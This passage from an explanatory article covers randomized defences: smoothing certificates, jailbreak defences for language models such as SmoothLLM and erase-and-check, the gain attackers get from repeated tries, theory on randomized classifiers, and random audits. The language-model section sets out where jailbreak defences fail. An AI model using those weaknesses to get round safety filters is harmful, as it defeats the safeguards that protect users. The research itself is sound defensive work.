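| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

One remedy is to clean each noisy copy with a denoising model before classifying it. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that methods without a denoiser lose accuracy faster as the certified distance grows.

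The certificate is also weak against attackers who change every pixel a little. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If the attacker changes all of them by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of only 0.64/√150,528 in each, less than half of one brightness step. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the same radius covers almost three steps. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that many kinds of noise besides Gaussian have the same problem. For a wide class of distributions that add independent noise to each value, the change per value that the certificate covers shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of values.

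It is less clear whether the ordinary radius also shrinks. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that it does, citing an upper limit that contains the factor 1/√d. But the limit's other factor, the typical length of the noise, grows in proportion to √d when σ is fixed. For Gaussian noise the two effects cancel, and the limit stays at about 5σ.

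The practical difficulty is that the classifier must withstand noise much larger than any change it certifies against. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that the noise in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, while the certified radius is at most about 4σ. For an ImageNet picture with σ = 0.5, the noise has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures can tolerate more noise and stay recognizable, so designers can raise σ along with the resolution.

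The amount of computation required has become a bigger obstacle as models have grown. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input as impractical for models that answer questions about pictures, and studies how much accuracy and radius remain with fewer samples. *RRISE* (2026) replaces the thousands of evaluations with one pass through a second network trained to predict their result, then uses conformal calibration to turn the prediction into a cautious lower bound on pA. In general, though, conformal calibration controls errors on average over inputs like those in the calibration data, while the original method's 99.9% confidence holds separately for each picture, including one that an attacker chose.

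### Language models

You can't add a small number to a word, so researchers who want to protect language models change the text in other ways. They are usually trying to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The best-known defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each and follows the majority of the model's responses.

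SmoothLLM's certificate, stated formally in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that an attacker's added text stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two small open models and found that the attack's success rate falls steadily but doesn't reach zero. In one case, their fitted curve gives 4.4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. They therefore let the attack succeed with a small probability ε after k changes, and they calculate that about ten copies are enough to stop such an attack at least 95% of the time.

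Their calculation treats ε as a property of each attack, but they estimate it from an average over many attacks. If a few attacks still work after almost any change, they will win the vote nearly every time, however many copies there are. An attacker could also search for text that still works after random changes, and no measurement on existing attacks can rule this out.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, repair the damaged copies, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, before the model reads them. They prove that a vote among n copies leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy does so with probability at least

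1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2n))

To stop an attack 95% of the time, each copy must lead to a refusal with probability 89% if there are 10 copies, or 62% if there are 100. But the theorem doesn't establish that any new attack meets this condition. If each copy leads to a refusal less than half the time, voting makes a refusal less likely than using a single copy would. For example, if each copy leads to a refusal 40% of the time, a vote among 100 copies leads to one only about 3% of the time.

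A method that hides tokens can give a certificate without assumptions about the attack. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the classifier sees a random 20 of them each time. If the attacker replaces two tokens, the classifier sees at least one of them 36% of the time, so the attacker can change at most 36% of the vote. Two replacements therefore can't overturn a decision that has more than 86% of the vote. Certifying against three replacements requires more than 99%, and certifying against four is impossible. Showing only 5 tokens raises the limit to 12 replacements, but the classifier must then judge the prompt from a twentieth of its text.

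*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach and trains the model to cope with hidden tokens. In its experiments, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. However, its condition for a certificate is too weak. Suppose the classifier sees one token out of ten, and six of the ten lead it to refuse. The condition certifies this refusal against five replacements, but an attacker can reverse the vote by replacing two of those six tokens. The measured drop in attack success doesn't depend on this condition.

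Erase-and-check is a deterministic alternative. It removes tokens from a prompt in many different ways and rejects the prompt if a safety filter flags any of the shortened versions. If the attacker only added tokens, and not too many, one of these versions is the original request, so the defence catches the attack whenever the filter would have flagged that request. Lin and colleagues note that the defence also tends to refuse harmless prompts, since a single false alarm on any version leads to rejection.

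All these guarantees for language models cover a single decision, such as whether to refuse. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certificates suit individual components, such as the part of a model that processes images. Certifying how a whole model writes text and follows instructions is still largely infeasible.

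## The case that randomness weakens a defence

The certificates in the last section came from averaging over so many noisy copies that the answer hardly ever varied. Many other defences give answers that vary more, because they randomly rotate a picture, resize it or add noise to it before classifying it. Their designers hoped that attackers couldn't prepare a picture for a change they couldn't predict. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that designers should avoid this kind of randomness where they can, because an attacker who fails can try again.

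Suppose a website uses a randomized classifier to block banned images, and the classifier lets one such image through 10% of the time. Someone whose upload fails can upload the same file again without knowing anything about the classifier. The chance that at least one upload succeeds is 65% after 10 tries and 99.5% after 50.

### Submitting the same picture again

If a randomized classifier labels a picture correctly with probability p and makes an independent random draw each time, it labels that picture correctly N times in a row with probability p^N.

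Now suppose the designer fixes the random bits in advance. The defence then gives the right answer for this picture with probability p, and it gives the same answer on every try. So the attacker fails all N times with probability p, compared with p^N with fresh draws. Since p^N is never larger than p, fresh draws never do better against this attacker, and they do worse whenever N > 1 and 0 < p < 1.

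Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. Its size depends on how the errors are distributed. The table compares two classifiers that are both right 90% of the time on a single try.

| Tries | Right 90% of the time on every picture | Always right on 90% of pictures, always wrong on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
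| 100 | 0.003% | 90% |

Voting over many noisy copies moves a classifier from the middle column towards the last one, but the result can still vary when the copies are closely split. If there are two possible labels and each copy picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote of 100 copies is right about 97% of the time. An attacker who can request 100 separate votes still has about a 94% chance of getting the wrong label at least once.

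To measure the effect, Lucas and colleagues used randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture, shuffled the results into groups of n, and took the most common label in each group as one prediction. From these predictions they calculated the probability of an error on each picture, and then the accuracy after any number of tries. For comparison, they built a version that used the same n noise patterns for every picture. At every n they tried, including the usual 100, accuracy fell as the number of tries grew with fresh noise but stayed the same with fixed noise. The full smoothing method can also abstain when a vote is close, which would make it rarer to get a wrong label by chance.

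*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) had already included the number of tries in its definition of security, defining an attacker's success rate through a game in which the attacker submits N samples. Submitting the samples one at a time is equivalent to submitting them all at once if the classifier is deterministic, but if it is randomized, the results also depend on the random draws.

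### What fixing the noise costs

Lucas and colleagues also claim that randomness contributes little to the robustness of these defences, even when the attacker has only one try. To test this, they made deterministic versions of three defences and attacked both the randomized and deterministic versions with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes a picture in many small steps. Each step goes in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and the total change stays within a limit. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

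Randomized smoothing had the same robust accuracy with fixed noise as with fresh noise once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the input. A second defence, which adds noise to a picture and then adjusts the picture to look more like the training data, gave nearly identical results with fixed and fresh noise.

The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates images by gradually cleaning up noise. Here the results were different:

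| Noise used by DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 67% |
| Two fixed patterns in turn | 83% |
| Three fixed patterns in turn | 88% |
| Fresh noise every time | 88% |

Lucas and colleagues point out that one fixed pattern keeps about three quarters of the robustness, and rightly conclude that most of it comes from the cleaning step. But the attack succeeds on 33% of pictures with one pattern and on 12% with fresh noise. This large difference contradicts their broader statement that making a defence deterministic doesn't reduce its robustness. The versions that alternate between patterns aren't deterministic, because their answer depends on which pattern is in use as well as on the picture.

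The middle rows are close to what we would expect if each attack worked against only one pattern. An attack that works on 33% of pictures with one pattern would succeed about 17% of the time if that pattern came up every second time, and 11% if it came up every third time, leaving robust accuracies of 83% and 89%. But the benefit of alternating depends on the attacker having only one try. An attacker who prepares a picture for one of three patterns and submits it three times is sure to meet that pattern, so the robust accuracy would fall back to about 67%.

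Fresh noise never repeats a pattern exactly, but each try gives the attacker another chance. If every picture had an 88% chance of a correct label on each try, accuracy would fall to 60% after four tries, which is worse than with one fixed pattern. If the attack always worked on the same 12% of pictures and never on the others, accuracy would stay at 88%. The experiment with repeated submissions covered only smoothing, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth for DiffPure.

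The 88% may also be too high, because noise can make an attack fail without making the classifier any safer. A better attack would look for changes that work with many noise patterns. If it found them, the gap between fixed and fresh noise would shrink.

### An attacker who varies the picture

Fixed noise stops an attacker from getting a new answer for the same file, but they can still change one pixel by an amount nobody can see and submit the result as a new picture. If the classifier had an independent 10% chance of getting each altered version wrong, 50 versions would help the attacker as much as 50 fresh draws.

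In practice, very similar pictures usually get the same answer under the same noise, so the attacker has to search more widely. But even if the system allows only one try, an attacker who knows the stored noise can search on their own computer and submit only a version that works. The defence then depends on whether any allowed version of the picture gets a wrong answer under the stored noise, which the p^N calculation doesn't measure.

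Ahmadi and colleagues proved a guarantee for stored draws that covers every allowed change, but it requires far too many draws to apply to a defence with one stored pattern. Lucas and colleagues note that the usual smoothing certificate relies on fresh samples, so it no longer holds when a small set of noise patterns is fixed and revealed. In their smoothing experiments, an attacker who knew the fixed patterns did no better than against fresh noise, which is encouraging but is evidence about only one attack.

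### Too little randomness to stop an attack

A random defence can also fail on the first try. Researchers usually attack one by averaging over many random draws to find the best direction for each step, a technique called expectation over transformation. They had broken many defences this way, and the common explanation was that ordinary attacks failed because of the randomness.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated the attacks on five published defences without this averaging, mostly using smaller steps and in some cases more of them. The attacks succeeded on between 96.1% and 100% of pictures, compared with 100% for the originals. Against one defence, 200 direction calculations were enough, whereas the original attack had used 30,000. They also tested a defence that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90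 degrees either way, and an ordinary attack with 50 steps fooled it every time.

The ordinary attack works because the defence makes a new random draw at every step of the attack. A misleading direction on one step tends to cancel out over the next few dozen steps, so the attack averages over the randomness even though it wasn't designed to.

Stronger noise makes a difference. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and tried to make the classifier give a particular wrong label. With 1,000 direction calculations, the attack succeeded on 34.8% of pictures without averaging and 40.3% with averaging. But noise this strong makes pictures hard to classify, so designers have to train the classifier on noisy pictures to recover its accuracy. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes much of the protection.

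### Robustness that comes from making mistakes

The argument is about invariance, the degree to which a classifier gives the same answer whatever noise the defence adds. If the noise never changed the answer, the attacker could ignore it. So the noise can interfere with an attack only if it sometimes changes the answer, and this also causes mistakes on ordinary pictures.

They prove this for a simple model in which each input is a single number. The inputs in one class average +1, those in the other average −1, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier checks whether the number is positive. The defence adds a random number with an average of 1, and the designer can compensate by moving the classifier's cutoff from 0 to 1. The table gives the results when the added number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift each input by 0.5.

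| Defence | Right without an attack | Still right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise, old cutoff | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise, new cutoff | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Noise, new cutoff, vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The third column shows that noise never helped: the defended classifier was right less often under attack than the undefended one. It looked more robust by the measure that Gao and colleagues use, shown in the last column, only because that measure leaves out the many mistakes the classifier had already made before the attack. This apparent benefit shrinks as the designer restores the accuracy, and it disappears when a vote over many draws brings back the original classifier exactly.

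Gao and colleagues found the same tradeoff in real classifiers. They tested up to six transformations from BaRT, a defence that applies several randomly chosen ones to each picture. Training the classifier on transformed pictures raised its accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded nearly every time. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label almost always failed before this training but succeeded much more often after it.

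The model doesn't show that every vote over noisy copies is useless, because its classifier has a single straight cutoff, which leaves the vote nothing to smooth out. A neural network's boundaries are much more irregular, and a vote can produce a different classifier with fewer weak points. Gao and colleagues accept that randomized smoothing still provides certificates, and that random changes can hinder an attacker who knows little about the defence and can submit only a few pictures.

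### Why random defences are hard to test

When an attack on a random defence fails, researchers can't easily tell why. There may be no small change that fools the classifier, or the noise may have led the attack in the wrong direction, which attackers can later fix. For three years, the full version of BaRT, which has 25 kinds of transformation, appeared much stronger than it was. To break it, researchers needed a complicated attack designed for it.

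Randomness also interferes with attacks that use only the classifier's answers. These attacks compare its answers on slightly different pictures, but a random defence can give different answers on the same picture. Evaluators often use such attacks to check whether a defence is merely hiding the directions that a standard attack follows, so randomness makes this check less reliable.

If the defence is deterministic, evaluators can check a small region by brute force. Lucas and colleagues choose one to six directions in which a picture can change, classify a grid of pictures altered along those directions, and check whether the standard attack finds mistakes for the same pictures. On an undefended classifier, one run of the standard attack found 92% of the vulnerable pictures that any of their methods found. On a classifier with a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, it found only 63%, while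 the grid found 95%. This suggests the defence made mistakes harder to find without removing them.

Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence should also test a deterministic version. If the deterministic version does as well, the randomness was unnecessary. If it does much worse, as with DiffPure, the designer needs to find out whether the randomness protects the classifier or only makes the test unreliable.

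### Mixtures when attacks have a cost

These experiments show that many random defences are weak, but not that all of them must be. Theorists have studied whether the best possible randomized classifier beats the best deterministic one, and their answers seem at first to conflict. The answer depends on which classifiers the designer can use, how many classes there are, whether the attacker is penalized for attacking, and how many tries the attacker gets.

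*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved that for any deterministic two-class classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers does better. The proof assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty for changing an input, for example because each change uses computing power or risks detection.

The mixture combines the original classifier with a second one. The attacker's best response to the original is to push inputs near the boundary over to the other side. The second classifier is the best response to this attack. It gives the opposite labels close to the boundary and agrees with the original elsewhere. For each input, the defender randomly chooses which classifier to use.

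Suppose the defender uses the original 80% of the time. The attacker scores 1 for each mistake and loses 0.3 for each input they change. The table shows the attacker's best average score for three kinds of input, where "near" means close enough for the attacker to push the input across the boundary.

| Input | Against the original | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary, original label right | 0.7 | 0.5 |
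| Near the boundary, original label wrong | 1 | 0.8 |
| Slightly further away, original label right | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the attacker's push now works only 80% of the time. In the middle row, the original classifier was wrong without any attack, and the second classifier corrects it 20% of the time. The bottom row contains inputs that were safe before. The attacker can now push them into the region where the second classifier is wrong, but this works only 20% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.3, so it isn't worthwhile.

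If attacks carried no penalty, the attacker would score 0.8, 1 and up to 0.2 against the mixture, compared with 1, 1 and 0 against the original. The mixture would protect some inputs and expose others, so it might do worse overall.

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture for CIFAR-10 and reported 55% robust accuracy. A single classifier trained on attacked pictures (adversarial training) reached 42%. Two other teams later broke the mixture with stronger attacks.

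### With two classes, a deterministic classifier can do as well

Pinot and colleagues' result no longer holds when attacks carry no penalty. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues proved in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023) that with two classes, for every randomized classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well under attack.

A spam filter shows how the proof works. Suppose a randomized filter blocks a message with probability s, which depends on the message. We can get the same behaviour by drawing a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and blocking the message if s is greater than t. Each value of t gives a deterministic filter.

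A spammer who can slightly reword a message will choose the version with the lowest s. That version is best whatever t is, so the spammer would gain nothing by learning t in advance. Similarly, someone who wants the filter to block a legitimate message will choose the version with the highest s, whatever t is. The randomized filter's error rate under attack is therefore the average of the deterministic filters' error rates, or higher in some unusual cases. At least one deterministic filter must do as well as that average.

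This is the averaging argument that Jaynes and Yudkowsky use. It usually fails against an adaptive opponent because the opponent can exploit knowledge of the draw, but here knowing the draw does not help the opponent.

If the randomized filter picks one of three simpler filters with equal probability, the theorem gives three deterministic rules to consider. The first blocks a message if at least one filter would block it, the second if at least two would, and the third only if all three would. One of these rules does at least as well as the random choice, though it may not be the majority rule. The rules need the results of all three filters, while the random choice needs only one.

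The deterministic rule may be more complicated than any the designer was willing to use. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points on a plane, one in the first class and three in the second, in which the designer can use only straight boundaries. The best straight boundary has an error rate of 1/3 under attack, and tossing a coin between two such boundaries lowers it to 1/4. A deterministic rule that chooses the first class only where both boundaries would choose it has an error rate of at most 1/6, but its boundary has a corner, so the designer can't use it. Randomness helps here only because the designer can't combine straight boundaries.

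### With three classes, randomness can be necessary

Suppose a classifier has to recognize three equally likely photographs, one of a dog, one of a wolf and one of a fox. The attacker can blur any two of them so that they become the same picture, but no picture could have come from all three.

A deterministic classifier must give each blurred picture one label. The dog is safe only if both pictures it can turn into are labelled "dog". But then the dog–wolf picture isn't labelled "wolf" and the dog–fox picture isn't labelled "fox", so neither the wolf nor the fox is safe. At most one animal can be safe, so the best possible accuracy under attack is 1/3.

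A randomized classifier can label each blurred picture by tossing a coin between the two possible animals. Its accuracy on each animal is then 1/2, whichever blurred picture the attacker chooses.

No randomized classifier can do better. Let d, w and f be the probabilities that the dog, wolf and fox get the right label under the best attack. The dog and wolf can become the same picture, and the probabilities of its labels can't add up to more than 1. So d + w ≤ 1, and the same is true of the other two pairs. Adding the three inequalities gives

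2(d + w + f) ≤ 3

so the average of d, w and f is at most 1/2.

The spam filter argument doesn't work here because the best attack depends on the draw. If the attacker knows the classifier will call the dog–wolf picture a wolf, they will use it to disguise the dog. If they know it will call the dog–fox picture a fox, they will use that one instead. With two classes, the attacker has only one wrong label to aim for.

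*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022) analysed an example of this kind with three points. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gave a general way to calculate the lowest possible error rate by linear programming. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) extended the example to any number of classes. If the attacker can make any two of K pictures look the same, but never three at once, a deterministic classifier gets at most 1/K right, while a coin toss still gets 1/2. With ten classes, the deterministic classifier gets at most 10% right and the coin toss gets 50%.

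They also found examples with a different structure. Suppose five pictures from different classes form a ring, and the attacker can make each one look the same as either of its neighbours. A deterministic classifier can't protect two neighbours at once, so it can protect at most two of the five, or 40%. Tossing coins gives 50%, as before. With only two classes, the pictures around such a ring would have to alternate between the classes, so the ring would have an even number of pictures. A deterministic classifier could then protect every second picture and also reach 50%.

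Researchers built these examples to show what is possible. We can't tell from them how often real photographs have such a structure. The 2025 paper also proves that deciding whether randomness would help by at least a given amount is computationally hard in general, even for a finite list of examples.

### When a mixture of two classifiers helps

Designers usually can't search through all possible classifiers. They may have just two trained networks and want to know whether to choose between them at random. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an exact condition. It depends on four groups of inputs:

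- a is the share for which the attacker can fool either classifier, but no single change fools both
- b is the share for which one change fools both
- c is the share for which the attacker can fool only the first classifier
- d is the share for which the attacker can fool only the second

Used alone, the first classifier has an error rate of a + b + c under attack, and the second has a + b + d. If the defender tosses a coin between them, the attacker always succeeds on the inputs in b and succeeds half the time on those in a, c and d. The error rate is then

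b + (a + c + d)/2

This is lower than both of the other rates exactly when a is greater than the difference between c and d, which is also the difference between the two classifiers' error rates. In that case, choosing between the classifiers with equal chances is best. Otherwise, no mixture has a lower error rate than the better classifier alone.

For example, suppose an attacker can fool both of two classifiers with the same change on 10% of inputs, and can fool both, but only with different changes, on 20%. On another 20% the attacker can fool only the first classifier, and on a further 20% only the second. Each classifier alone then has an error rate of 50% under attack, and choosing between them by coin toss lowers it to 40%. This improvement is hard to get in practice because a change that fools one neural network often fools another, so few inputs require different changes.

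The formula also shows that Pinot and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, 55% accuracy under attack, was too high. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that an attacker can fool the second classifier in that mixture on every picture. The first classifier was right at most 42% of the time under attack. The formula implies that no mixture of two such classifiers can be right more than half the time under attack, so the attacks in the original test must have missed changes to the pictures that would have worked.

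Dbouk and Shanbhag then trained sets of classifiers specifically for random selection. On CIFAR-10, a single network had a robust accuracy of 48.7%, and choosing at random among four networks of the same size raised it to 52.1%. A deterministic method that combines the outputs of four networks also reached about 52% but needed four times as much computation per image, so the main benefit of randomness in this case was less computation.

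### The number of tries

All these theoretical results measure the average error rate when the attacker has one try at each input, and changing the measure can reverse the result. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explicitly contrast this setting with that of Lucas and colleagues, whose attacker needs only one success in N tries.

In the example with three animals, the coin toss gives an accuracy of 1/2 on the first try. If the attacker can submit the blurred picture twice, the classifier is right both times with probability 1/4, which is less than the 1/3 that a deterministic classifier guarantees. The deterministic classifier always protects the same animal, so its accuracy stays at 1/3 however often the attacker tries.

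Fixing the coin tosses in advance doesn't solve the problem. The attacker can no longer get a new answer for the dog–wolf picture, but they can submit the dog–fox picture instead. If the two fixed tosses are independent, both answers are "dog" with probability 1/4, the same as with fresh tosses. The only improvement is that a third attempt doesn't help the attacker.

Repeated tries also remove the benefit of choosing at random between two classifiers. For each input, the attacker finds a change that fools at least one of them and submits the result until the defender uses a classifier it fools. The error rate rises towards a + b + c + d, which can't be lower than the error rate of the worse classifier alone. In the example above, it rises from 40% to 70%, although either classifier alone would have stayed at 50%.

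The appropriate measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. The website in the first example allowed unlimited uploads without penalty, so even a small chance of error per upload would eventually let the banned image through. If the website permanently blocked the uploader after three rejections, the chance of success would be 27%. The same calculation applies to anyone who can ask a language model the same question many times.

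## Do random audits deter and detect more than predictable ones?

Unlike the uploader who lost nothing each time the website refused a banned image, someone who cheats on a tax return or a safety report usually loses something when caught, so every extra attempt adds to the risk. Auditors can rarely check everything, so they depend on that risk to deter cheating. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the mathematical study of this problem to 1960s work on arms control and disarmament.

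### How much checking deters a violator

Suppose a violator gains g if nobody checks a case and loses L if an auditor does, while obeying the rules is worth 0. If the auditor checks each case with probability p, breaking the rules is worth

(1 − p)g − pL

on average. This is negative when

p > g/(g + L)

If g = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10%. The violator breaks even at that rate and can expect to lose by cheating at any higher rate.

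Now suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a year and its auditor always checks the 100 whose numbers end in 7. This rule also covers 10% of cases. But once suppliers learn it, they can overcharge on any of the other 900 invoices and gain 1 each time at no risk. A harsher penalty wouldn't deter them, because nobody checks those invoices. Under random checking, however, raising L from 9 to 99 would cut the threshold from 10% to 1%.

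A known rule can therefore deter violations everywhere only if it covers every case. A partial rule may work for a while if the auditor keeps it secret, but suppliers can work it out by comparing which invoices were questioned. An auditor who selects invoices at random can announce that 10% will be checked and needs to hide only which ones, just as the defender could announce how often the guard would stand at each target.

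The formula assumes that a check always reveals a violation. If a check reveals one with probability d, the chance of being caught is p × d, and the threshold rises to g/(d(g + L)). With d = 0.5, the auditor has to check more than 20% of invoices. If d is below 0.1, even checking every invoice isn't enough, and the auditor needs better checks or larger penalties.

### When the violator can see the budget run out

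Fixed budgets cause another problem. Suppose an inspector has the budget for only one visit to a factory over two weeks. The operator sees the visit when it happens, and wants to break the rules once, with the same gain and loss as before. If the inspector comes in the first week, the operator can safely break the rules in the second.

Let a be the probability that the inspector comes in the first week rather than the second. Breaking the rules in the first week is worth (1 − a) − 9a, or 1 − 10a, to the operator. Waiting is worth a, because the operator then breaks the rules in the second week only if the inspector has already come. The inspector does best by making these values equal, which gives a = 1/11. The operator still gains 1/11 on average, even though the inspector visits in half of all weeks, five times the 10% threshold.

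The inspector could instead decide independently each week whether to visit, with a probability of, say, 11%. Breaking the rules would then lose money in either week, whatever had happened before. The inspector would make only 0.22 visits on average over the two weeks, but would have to come twice about 1% of the time. A budget that allows an occasional second visit therefore deters more than a budget that guarantees exactly one visit.

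### Finding violations that have already happened

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the inspector two aims: to deter illegal activity and, if it happens anyway, to detect it with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. Audits that nobody has heard of may detect violations but can't deter them. The number of violations found is a poor measure of success, because a programme that deters everybody will find none.

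Suppose k of N cases contain violations, and an auditor checks n cases drawn at random, without repeats. The chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − C(N − k, n)/C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n cases from N. The fraction is the share of possible samples that miss every violation. For 1,000 cases:

| Violations (k) | Chance that 100 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
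|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
| 20 | 88% | 138 |

These figures also assume that checks catch every violation they examine. If they miss half, the chance of finding at least one of 20 falls from 88% to about 64%.

Checking the 100 invoices ending in 7 works as well as checking a random sample if the violations are honest mistakes unrelated to invoice numbers. But if suppliers know the rule and put all 20 violations in other invoices, the check finds none of them. A random sample of 100 has an 88% chance of catching at least one violation in both cases, as long as the suppliers can't predict which invoices will be checked.

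A single violation, shown in the top row of the table, has a 90% chance of escaping a 10% sample. If that violation is catastrophic, catching it afterwards may not help much, so the audit has to deter it. Deterrence is also harder here, because the gain may be large while the penalty can't exceed what the violator has to lose. For a firm that would gain 100 and can lose at most 100 before going bankrupt, the deterrence formula gives a required checking rate above 50%. For such violations, it is often better to check every case, or to make the act physically difficult, than to sample.

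### Checking risky cases more often

Auditors usually know that some cases are riskier than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 invoices are large, and the supplier gains 6 by overcharging on a large invoice and 1 on a small one. If the penalty is 9 for either, the thresholds are 6/15, or 40%, for large invoices and 10% for small ones. Deterring both takes just over 40 checks of large invoices and 90 of small ones, or about 130 total. An auditor who checked all invoices at the same rate would need more than 400.

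This weighting is based on what a violator stands to gain. Auditors may also want to weight cases by where they found violations in the past, but this is riskier. Suppose the 1,000 cases contain one violation, and experience suggests an 80% chance that it is in a particular group of 100. The table compares three ways to allocate 100 checks.

| Plan | Chance of detection if the past pattern holds | Chance of detection if the violator avoids the checks |
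|---|---|---|
| 100 drawn from all cases | 10% | 10% |
| All 100 in the risky group | 80% | 0% |
| 50 drawn from the risky group, 50 from the rest | 41% | 5.6% |

Checking the whole risky group works best for finding accidental violations and violators who don't know how the auditor chooses, but it won't catch someone who does know and can move the violation elsewhere. The mixed plan gives up about half of the benefit to keep some chance of catching such a person. Uniform sampling is best only in the last column, so it suits an auditor who has little reliable information about risk or expects violators to learn the weights and move freely between cases.

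### Evidence from roads and taxes

The clearest test of random auditing would compare audits chosen by a secret draw with the same number chosen by a known rule. None of the following studies made this comparison, although some came close.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told the villages in randomly chosen subdistricts that auditors would certainly come. After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken used this data to estimate what each road had cost, and compared the estimate with what the village said it had spent.

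About 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. One version of the statistical analysis found a reduction of only 4.8 percentage points, but when Olken included related works such as culverts and retaining walls, every version found a reduction of about nine points. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, which suggests that the threat of an audit mattered more than any corrections the auditors asked for.

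Olken used chance only to choose which villages to warn. The warned villages knew they would be audited, so the result is evidence for more auditing and for predictable auditing. It also shows that even certain audits can achieve little when the other terms in the formula are small. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were matters such as missing receipts or improper tendering, which don't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose.

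Officials in the warned villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives. The auditors inspected accounts and construction but didn't examine who got the work. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption replaced another. The inspection game predicts such a shift when people know what an auditor will look at. Choosing at random what to examine might have prevented this substitution, even though officials knew the audit date.

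Tax authorities have more control over how likely an audit appears. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year they sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves. Some letters said the recipient would certainly be audited, while others said that half of the people who received the letter would be audited.

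Earlier audits and letters threatening an audit both increased self-reported income, and the letters had a larger effect when they announced a higher probability of an audit. A 50% chance of an audit therefore deterred some evasion, but less than the certainty of one. This fits the model but doesn't separate the effect of unpredictability from that of the audit rate. To separate them, the authorities would have had to tell one group exactly which half of its members they would audit.

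Neither the audits nor the letters affected income that employers and banks report directly to the authorities, where there was almost no evasion to begin with. A computer can compare every tax return with these reports, so a person who leaves out their salary faces a deterministic check. Where checking every case this way is practical, random sampling adds nothing.

### Brazil's audit lotteries

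Brazil made random selection part of enforcement in 2003, when the federal government began to choose municipalities by lottery and audit how they had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, count 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. Officials hold the draws in public alongside the national lottery, so anyone can see that they aren't targeting political opponents. Auditors then inspect a random selection of projects in each municipality, spending one or two weeks going through documents and checking, for example, whether a school that the municipality paid for exists.

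The draw can be public because it comes after the spending. The auditors look at transfers from the previous three or four years, and a mayor who learns that the municipality has been selected can't go back and spend the money honestly. The mayor could still forge some receipts, but that won't produce a school that was never built. The result of a draw therefore has to stay secret only until it is too late to change the conduct being audited.

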